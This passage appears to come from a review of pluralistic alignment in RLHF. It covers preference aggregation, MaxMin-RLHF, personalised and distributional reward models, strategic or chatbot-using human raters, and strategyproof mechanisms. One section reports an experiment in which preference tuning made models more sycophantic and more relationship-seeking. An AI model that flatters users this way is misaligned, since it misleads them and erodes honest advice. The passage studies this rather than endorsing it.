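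### When a product has to give one answer

A chatbot often has to choose between users' preferences, since it can't both refuse a request and comply with it. Zhang and colleagues note that developers concerned about disagreement often impose a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users think the model should, or asking for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, though critical of aggregation, accept that there are limits to how pluralistic a single model can be.

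Amplifying the majority can be the sensible choice when everyone cares equally about getting the response they prefer. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, but the model can't tell which users prefer which. If it randomly writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, a user gets their preferred response with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If it always writes A, the probability is 0.6.

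This argument works for one question at a time. Gârbacea argues that over many questions, a single model fits almost nobody well. If preferences on length, formality and directness each split 60–40 and are independent, only 22% of people are in the majority on all three. The single-question argument also assumes that the model knows nothing about the user. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each valuing their preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed policy averages 0.5, but a policy that can recognise the types averages 1. Many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found were about length and format, and users can tell the model what they want on both.

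People may also accept answers that aren't their favourite. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts about local life as acceptable or not, with three responses and three raters per prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more raters. Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner discards valid answers rooted in different cultural perspectives. For instance, one can date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

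The 79% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Raters accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The figure therefore shows that raters were fairly easy to satisfy, and the case for distinct cultural perspectives rests on the handful of examples and written justifications the researchers present. A reward model also needn't discard the runner-up, since it can give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores. And if most people find several answers acceptable, choosing one of them does less harm than a forced comparison would suggest.

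Disagreement is hardest to handle when people reject each other's preferred answer. Alternatives to a single reward include methods that protect the worst-off group and Gârbacea's proposal to let models adapt to individuals within universal safety limits. But the PRISM participants also disagreed about content restrictions, so a developer who personalises everything else still has to choose one set of limits for everyone.

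## Methods that represent more than one set of preferences

A developer who wants to replace the single pooled reward first has to decide what a model should do when people disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

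- **Overton pluralism** covers the range of reasonable views. The model's answer sets out all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism** follows a stated perspective. If the user asks for an answer that puts people with limited mobility first, the model reasons consistently from that priority.
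- **Distributional pluralism** matches a population's shares of opinion. If many users ask the model to pick one position, it picks the broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% of the time and no change 20% of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for giving advice, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and a poor choice can give a fringe view as much room as a well-supported one. Steerable pluralism suits customisation, though a broad label such as a nationality can lead a model to produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys, but a model built this way would express a harmful view in proportion to the share of the population that holds it.

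Success at one aim doesn't guarantee success at another, so each needs its own test. For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold. A model that lists five positions on the streets, including all three real ones, has a coverage of 100% but a validity of only 60%. For steerable pluralism, a change in the answer isn't enough, because it also has to move closer to what people with that perspective think. For distributional pluralism, one common measure is the total variation distance between the model's shares $P$ and the human shares $Q$:

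$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The distance can be small even when the model leaves out an answer that some people prefer. If people split 70–20–10 over three answers and the model splits 70–30–0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the third answer, which one person in ten would choose.

### Whose preferences count

Each of these tests compares the model with a group of people, so the result depends on whether that group is a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age group. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example of two groups of equal size. In the first group 80% prefer option A, and in the second 20% do, so the overall split is 50/50. A model that assigns 20% to the first group and 80% to the second also produces a 50/50 split. It matches the whole population exactly, with a total variation distance of zero, but badly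 misrepresents both groups, with a distance of 0.6 from each.

Real surveys contain similar patterns. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A model tuned to the national figures could match them and still misrepresent both groups.

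Dividing respondents into smaller groups reveals more of these differences but makes each group's estimate less certain. A percentage based on 50 respondents has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a model that reproduces it exactly may be reproducing sampling error.

Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, 29 qualified for their matrix of aims and populations. Some appear in more than one cell, which makes 38 entries:

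| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The steerable cell is empty partly because of the definitions, since steering a model towards a perspective usually means steering it away from the population as a whole. The two empty Overton cells are more informative, because they mean that no eligible work checked whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup find defensible. Wu and Bodhwani coded the works without a second, independent coder, so another reviewer might fill some cells differently.

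They also leave personalisation out of the matrix, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a model represents disagreement in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model follows the user's own values.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of raters its own reward model and then train one policy for all of them. If $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$, the policy solves

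$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The developers need to know which choices came from the same rater and to decide how many groups to look for, but they don't need to know in advance who belongs to which group. The algorithm starts with one rough reward model per group. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model to the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each step of policy training then identifies the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

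Suppose that 60% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value B at 1 and A at 0. Both groups value a compromise response at 0.55. Always writing A gives the highest average value, 0.60. Under the max-min rule (ignoring the KL penalty), the model always writes the compromise instead, which lowers the average to 0.55 but raises the second group's value from 0 to 0.55.

The max-min rule's choice does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If the second group were 1% of users, the rule would still choose the compromise, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. The result therefore depends heavily on how the groups are defined. *MPO* (2025) relates the rule to multi-objective RLHF, which maximises a weighted average of several rewards. The max-min rule is the case in which the weights are always those that give the policy its lowest average.

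The rule also has to compare how well off different groups are, but pairwise choices don't determine the zero point of each group's scores. Developers have to choose it, for example by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tülu 2 7B, using GPT-4 to simulate raters with written preferences. Each of their three datasets had two groups of raters. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model's accuracy on one dataset was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

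They then measured how often each tuned policy beat the original model by each group's standards. These are averages over the three datasets:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55% | 45% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over that row is only about 1 point for the first group and 4 for the second, which could be chance with 50 test prompts per dataset. Most of the improvement over the top row may come from balanced data, which a developer could also get by recruiting more raters from the minority.

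In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. But a review can easily be both, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when the two groups' preferences conflict.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove an "impossibility result" showing that, under assumptions that include linear rewards, a policy trained on a single reward falls short of a group's ideal policy by at least a certain amount. This minimum is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. A policy trained on several rewards can also fall short, because no single policy, including the one that MaxMin-RLHF produces, can be ideal for two groups with different ideal policies.

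### Rewards for individual people

A personalised reward model can avoid this compromise by taking the user as an extra input, so that the same response can score well for one person and badly for another. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) writes this reward as $r_u(x,y\mid\mathcal{C}_u)$, where $\mathcal{C}_u$ is a set of the user's past comparisons. The model infers the user's tastes from these comparisons and then predicts the user's choices on other pairs.

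Individual preferences are hard to learn because each person supplies so little data. According to *EXACT* (2026), the PRISM dataset has about 20 comparisons per person. In that paper, separate reward models trained for each of ten PRISM users had an average accuracy of between 50% and 59%, depending on the base model, compared with 50% for guessing. New users keep arriving, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a practical system has to infer their preferences from a few comparisons instead of retraining for each of them. Public data for testing such systems is also scarce. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several candidate responses.

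One way round the shortage is to let users share most of what the model learns. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with a personalised version of DPO. The model represents each person by ten learned vectors, which it places in front of the prompt. Each person's vectors are a weighted mix of components common to all users, so an individual's ratings mainly have to set the weights. The loss is

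$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\rho(y_w;u)}{\rho(y_l;u)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\rho(y_w;u_0)}{\rho(y_l;u_0)}\Big)\Big]$$

where $\rho(y;u)$ is the factor by which tuning has changed the probability of response $y$ for user $u$. The first term fits the actual user. The second fits a generic user $u_0$, whose vectors the model uses for people it has never met. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

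Researchers usually test personalised models on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues instead brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, two years after they gave their ratings. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic Llama model, the same model tuned with ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings, the version tuned to individuals, and a Llama model prompted with a description of the participant.

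Participants preferred both tuned models to the generic one and to the one with the description, even though the descriptions used 38 times as many tokens. But the model tuned to individuals was only marginally better than the one tuned on pooled ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest this may be because people with different tastes tend to ask different things, so a pooled model can learn some of their preferences from the prompts alone. It may also be that people's tastes had changed in two years or that each person had given too few ratings. This method gained little from individual preferences, but they could still be important.

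Simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they predicted individual judgments far less accurately than people's own consistency would allow. This casts some doubt on evidence that comes only from simulations, including the larger MaxMin-RLHF experiments.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can also represent disagreement without knowing who the user is, by predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. Suppose that everyone values a cautious answer at 0.6, while half of users value a blunt answer at 1.0 and the other half value it at 0.3. The blunt answer has the higher average, 0.65, but its standard deviation is 0.35. If the developer subtracts one standard deviation from each average, the cautious answer scores higher, at 0.60 compared with 0.30. The developer can choose between the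 average and the adjusted score based on how much they are willing to risk annoying people, which they couldn't do if the model predicted only a single reward for each response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, the method their paper takes its name from, can predict a mean and a variance for each response, which amounts to assuming a bell curve. For the blunt answer, that curve would peak at 0.65, a value that nobody holds. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid assuming any particular shape by borrowing the technique behind many image generators. In training, they mix random noise $\epsilon$ into a known reward $r_0$ and teach the model to predict the noise:

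$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat\epsilon(r_t,t,h)-\epsilon\big\|^2, \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $h$ is a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the original reward remains at noise level $t$. To score a response, the reward model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until a reward is left. Repeating this with fresh noise gives a sample of rewards, whose distribution can have several peaks.

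Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with scores for up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. On five benchmarks, their method matched or beat other designs that used the same data and base model. They also compared its predictions with repeated human ratings and found that the predictions had more peaks where people disagreed more. A policy trained on its rewards also improved, but for standard RLHF they average the sampled rewards into one number. The improvement is therefore evidence that the average is better, but it doesn't show that the policy serves people with different views.

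They trained a second version on 273,000 preference pairs that had no scores. They gave the winner and loser of each pair artificial rewards one point apart and added a Bradley–Terry term. The model can learn about disagreement from such data only indirectly, when similar responses win in some pairs and lose in others. Datasets with several labels per comparison give more direct evidence, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such datasets. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to AI judges, training them to predict how people's verdicts would split instead of a single correct verdict.

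These predictions don't identify who holds which view, so a developer can use them to spot a divisive response, but the model can't use them to choose the version a given user would like. An alternative is to show users the range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several perspectives in its answer. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their outputs.

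### The dispute over personalisation

Even if personalisation worked perfectly, developers might not want a model to give each user what that user prefers. Two position papers from June 2026 take opposing sides. Gârbacea argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and that it respects their right to set their own preferences. She cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. Kirk and colleagues found a much smaller effect, but they measured which model people liked in conversation.

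Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reply in effect that AI should not be aligned to preferences, whether pooled or personal. People say they want accurate and honest AI, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan argue that local preferences can also sustain institutions that people would like to escape. In a survey of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten respondents said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. A model that adapts to this custom would help users get ahead and help keep the custom going.

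Kazeev and Phan propose training AI to be competent, as judged by results. For example, a business plan would earn a reward if the business succeeded, whatever the user thought of the plan. The AI would also have to be accurate, honest and lawful, and developers would never relax these requirements to gain approval. Provided the requirements are met, Kazeev and Phan welcome pluralism, both in matters such as language and formality and in real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

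The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Gârbacea's universal limits cover factual accuracy as well as safety, and she would allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. They differ mainly in what the model learns from. Gârbacea would still train it on people's preferences, within limits, whereas Kazeev and Phan would replace approval with outcomes wherever possible. Their approach has trouble when people disagree about which outcome matters. They accept that one could judge advice about education by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they would choose among these according to the user's goals, so their approach still depends on preferences.

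The floor also doesn't clearly exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want it to. One of their main examples is the physical punishment of children. About 30% of adults worldwide consider it necessary, and Kazeev and Phan note that it is legal in the home in more than 130 jurisdictions. To be accurate, a model would have to report the evidence that the practice harms children, but a rule against endorsing it would need a further principle, such as children's rights. They defend the floor against the charge of cultural bias by saying that each part has an external benchmark. A principle about rights has none, so this defence wouldn't cover it.

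Both sides worry that personalisation encourages flattery. A model that learns what a user likes to hear can confirm the user's beliefs, and Gârbacea lists filter bubbles, manipulation and locking users into their current values among the risks. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can respect many viewpoints across a population and still defer to each user, so that nobody meets a view they disagree with.

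Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives some support to this worry. Tuning made the models more sycophantic, more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier. But the model tuned on pooled ratings changed in the same way, so personalisation can't be the only cause. Both models were trained on ratings that people gave on the spot. Gârbacea adds that pooled models can narrow debate, citing research in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She proposes personalising models while requiring some diversity of viewpoints, but does not test whether users would accept this.

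### The RLHF trilemma

The methods so far add groups, individuals or distributions to RLHF, all of which cost more data and computation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, claim that this cost has no way round it. According to their "alignment trilemma", no form of RLHF can be representative, tractable and robust at once. Representative means that the learned estimate of a policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of its average value to the population:

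$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[V_h(\pi)\big]-\hat V(\pi)\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

where $V_h(\pi)$ is the policy's value to person $h$ and $\hat V(\pi)$ is the estimate. Tractable means that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Robust means that the policy stays acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$ under disturbances such as poisoned data or a change in users.

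Sahoo and colleagues say they prove that being both representative and robust requires on the order of $2^d$ operations, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of context. At $d = 50$ that is about $10^{15}$. But they label the trilemma an informal statement, and the paper contains no written-out proof. In their limitations section, they describe their arguments as "complexity sketches" and acknowledge that they have no empirical validation.

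The definitions don't support the claim well either. Representativeness concerns only the average, so a policy that ignores every minority could satisfy the definition. If values lie between 0 and 1 and people can report them, about 38,000 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate one policy's average value to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, however large the population. Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement for global representation at 10 to 100 million samples. Comparing many policies would take more than 38,000 people, but the definition doesn't imply their figure.

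The paper defines robustness using disturbances drawn at random, whereas its argument that robustness is intractable assumes the policy must survive the worst possible disturbance. Finding the worst case is intractable for some sets of disturbances, but that doesn't make it intractable for the ones developers face. The full version of the bound also divides by $n$, which stands for population size elsewhere in the paper. Taken literally, the bound implies that larger populations are easier to serve, the opposite of what the paper argues.

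The trilemma is therefore a conjecture, though some of its parts have better support than the whole. Chakraborty and colleagues proved, under their assumptions, that a single reward underserves distinctive groups. Recruiting a wider range of raters also plausibly gives a dishonest rater more opportunities. Sahoo and colleagues suggest deliberately relaxing one of the three demands, for instance by representing about 30 core values drawn from human rights or by defending only against likely attacks. They also estimate that current systems, which they say learn from about a thousand samples, could improve a great deal before reaching any theoretical limit.

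## Raters who report strategically

The methods described so far allow for mistakes and disagreement but assume that raters answer sincerely. But raters paid a fixed fee per item can earn more by rushing or by handing the work to a chatbot, and those who care how the final model behaves may gain by misstating what they want. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the journalist Cox (2026) quotes a contractor who admitted trying to sabotage models' training but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

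### Pay and chatbots

Low pay and tight deadlines make shortcuts attractive. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The workers' median wage was 15 dollars an hour, and only 30% said they were paid while waiting for tasks. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

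Some raters use chatbots. Cox found that several people working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for it, and one contractor said this happens "all the time". An internal document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical chatbot punctuation and very fast work, and their instructions forbid detection software as unreliable. There was an earlier case at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. According to internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained and Futurism summarised, contributors to a project for Google submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and many were still paid. These reports show that the practice exists, but they don't give the share of labels it affects.

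Related studies of crowdsourcing platforms have estimated how many workers use language models. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote summaries with a language model. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid people to fill in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested it, which came to 84% of 49 participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% of 50 on Prolific, a platform geared towards academic research. The Mechanical Turk figure may partly reflect coordinated accounts, since 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses.

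*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had crowdsourced written answers said they had seen some that came from language models. Of those 44, 28 cited unusually fast work as a sign. But the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372. This difference could be chance, but it may also mean that people use chatbots more to save effort than to save time.

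Efforts to stop crowd workers from using language models work only partly. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports that asking workers not to use the models, and making it harder to do so, cut use by about half, from around 30%. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using language models, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question.

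All of these estimates concern written answers. A rater who compares two replies only has to click, which leaves no pasted text or telltale style, so these figures can't be used to infer how often raters let a chatbot choose. Xu and Malkin also suspect that some people used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. Only 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question that leading chatbots answer correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants. Careless clicks act much like the random flips described earlier, but raters who consult the same chatbot would all share its errors.

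### Exaggeration

Suppose that three raters help to set how formal a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that they want 2, 4 and 6. If they answer truthfully and the developer averages their answers, the result is 4. But if the third rater claims to want 10, the average rises to 5.33, which is closer to the 6 they want. If the first rater then answers 0 and the second answers 2, the average returns to 4, and no rater can get a result they prefer by changing only their own answer. The developer gets the same average as from truthful answers, but none of the individual answers matches what the rater wants.

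Taking the median, the middle answer, removes this incentive. The median is 4 when everyone is truthful, and it stays at 4 if the third rater claims 10. The third rater can change it only by answering below 4, which moves it further from 6. Researchers call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Raters who make pairwise comparisons cannot exaggerate on a scale, but they can still gain by answering falsely. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters have this incentive once they understand how the developer combines their answers, and traces it to the Borda count implicit in RLHF. In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, so B has the highest Borda count, 0.7 against 0.6 for A. If everyone in the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4, C's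 rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. A would also win if only slightly more than a third of the majority did this.

### One rater against the rest

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the problem with $k$ raters, each of whom values a response by a weighted sum of its features:

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i\cdot f(x,y)$$

Here $f(x,y)$ lists $d$ known features of the response, such as its length or warmth, and $w_i$ contains rater $i$'s weights. Each rater compares $n$ preset pairs of responses and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers as if they were real. The developer wants the policy with the highest average welfare,

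$$W(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi)$$

where $J_i(\pi)$ is the average reward that rater $i$ really gets from policy $\pi$. Let $\hat\pi(D_i,D_{-i})$ be the policy that a training method produces from rater $i$'s answers $D_i$ and everyone else's answers $D_{-i}$. The method is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{\text{true}},D_{-i}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^{\text{false}},D_{-i}))\big]$$

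for every rater, every set of false weights and every set of answers from the others. It is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof if a rater can never gain more than $\varepsilon$ by lying.

In this model, raters can exaggerate their preferences even though they only pick which response is better. Stronger preferences produce more consistent choices, so a rater with a weak preference can fake a strong one by always choosing the same way.

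Kleine Buening and colleagues show how a rater can manipulate an existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, by misreporting their preferences. The method estimates each rater's reward separately and maximises the average, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both raters are truthful, the method chooses A, because its total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the method chooses B. The lie raises the first rater's real reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0. A rater can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF with a similar lie.

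One rater can do much more harm by claiming to care about a feature that nobody values. Suppose ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about a minor feature, also with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. Response B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on the minor feature and 1 on a third feature that nobody cares about. A is worth 9.9 in total and B is worth 0.01. If the eleventh rater instead claims a weight of 10 on the third feature, B appears to be worth 10 and is chosen. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a general version of this example to prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare.

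The example depends on one rater being able to claim a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, which is possible because the method fits a separate reward to each rater. Standard RLHF pools the comparisons, so if all eleven raters judge every pair, one rater can change a response's win rate by at most about 9 percentage points. A single dishonest rater therefore has much less influence under standard RLHF, although a sizeable group can still change the outcome, as in the Borda example.

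### The cost of strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof method achieves, for some populations, at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about rules that choose one winner from voters' rankings. If such a rule can elect at least three candidates and no voter can gain by lying, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects the favourite of one particular voter.

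To apply the theorem, they turn an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a response with a feature of its own. Each rater values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and the others at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater or choose from no more than two fixed responses. Neither option is safe:

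- If the method always follows rater 1, suppose that rater 1 ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method chooses A, worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost $k$.
- If the method only ever chooses between A and B, suppose that everyone ranks two other responses first and second. The method then achieves almost nothing.

Randomising doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules limited to two candidates. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. Picking a rater at random and choosing their favourite gives an average welfare of about 0.1, while the shared second choice would give almost 1.

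These populations are extreme, and the loss will often be smaller. The theorem also applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes and raters may rank them in any order. With only two responses, a simple majority vote is strategyproof.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a remedy that breaks the problem into two-way choices. They assume that a policy can set the average level of each feature anywhere within a fixed range, independently of the others, so the achievable combinations form a hyperrectangle (a box with one dimension per feature). The best policy for a given set of weights then sets each feature to the top of its range if its weight is positive and to the bottom if its weight is negative. Each rater in effect votes for more or less of each feature.

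Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. For each rater, find the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that best explain that rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, containing the weights that are reasonably compatible with the rater's answers.
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median across raters for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a whole set of medians.
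4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. In the example with eleven raters, ten put no weight on the third feature, so its median weight is 0 whatever the eleventh rater claims. The pessimistic scoring in the last step accounts for uncertainty by penalizing policies whose value is unclear from the data.

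If the developer knew each rater's reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With estimates, the most a rater can gain by lying is, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is larger when rater $i$'s comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good coverage of the best policy only. Here the data have to cover every policy, because a lie might lead to any of them. The welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most about

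$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the raters' data cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

That requirement is hard to meet. With $n = 20$, roughly what PRISM has per person, the factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ exceeds 1 as soon as there are more than 20 features, and a language model's internal representation of a response has thousands. The assumption that the features form a box is also hard to meet in practice, because some features conflict. For example, a reply can't be as short as possible and as detailed as possible at once.

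The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how strongly people feel, which can be a loss when strong feelings are sincere. In the earlier population, 60% slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. B is better on average, but the median rater prefers A, however many raters the developer adds. Welfare is guaranteed to approach the optimum only if the median weights approach the average weights. They do if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, but not in a lopsided population like this one.

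Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also use two-way votes, but derive them differently. They treat a model's future work as a series of choices between two responses and use the raters' reported preferences to hold a vote on each choice. Only the direction of a preference counts, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating, and they prove that the procedure is strategyproof. They also show that standard RLHF is strategyproof in the special case where raters always pick the response they prefer and the same mix of raters judges every kind of question. The resulting model acts as if it picked a rater at random each time, weighted by their share of the labels, and followed that rater's wishes. A small $\beta$ breaks this result because the policy then favours the majority by more than its share. They assume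 that the developer already has each rater's reported preferences, so they leave out the estimation errors that complicate the median method.

### Payments and changing weights

Economists often deal with false reports by charging people for their influence on the outcome. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes to others. In the example of the two raters who care about detail and warmth, the method chooses A if the first rater is truthful. The second rater prefers A anyway, so the first pays nothing and keeps a reward of 0.5. If the first lies and gets B, the second loses 0.5, so the first must pay 0.5 out of a reward of 0.75. That leaves 0.25, which is less than the first would get by telling the truth.

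*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies this approach to groups that each submit a reward model for a shared language model. It shows that when the developer maximises total welfare without payments, groups can gain by misreporting in most circumstances. Unlike the median, VCG payments let the developer account for strong preferences, but they require participants to put a monetary value on the model's behaviour and to pay for changing it. That might suit companies that jointly commission a model, but it seems unrealistic for raters who earn 15 dollars an hour.

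Other schemes pay raters for informative answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two that work without a known right answer. Output agreement rewards raters for matching one another. The Bayesian truth serum also asks them to predict other people's answers, and rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Such payments can encourage effort, but have little effect on a rater who cares more about the model than the bonus. Paying for agreement also penalises people with unusual tastes, and could reward raters who use the same chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, answers suspected of coming from chatbots were more alike than the other participants' answers.

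*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) changes raters' influence instead of their pay. Raters give feedback over $T$ rounds, and the developer adjusts the weight of each rater's answers from round to round. The paper measures success by regret, the total shortfall compared with relying on the most accurate rater from the start. Under its weighting, raters report truthfully and regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. It does not shrink to zero under a plain average, because regret then grows in proportion to $T$.

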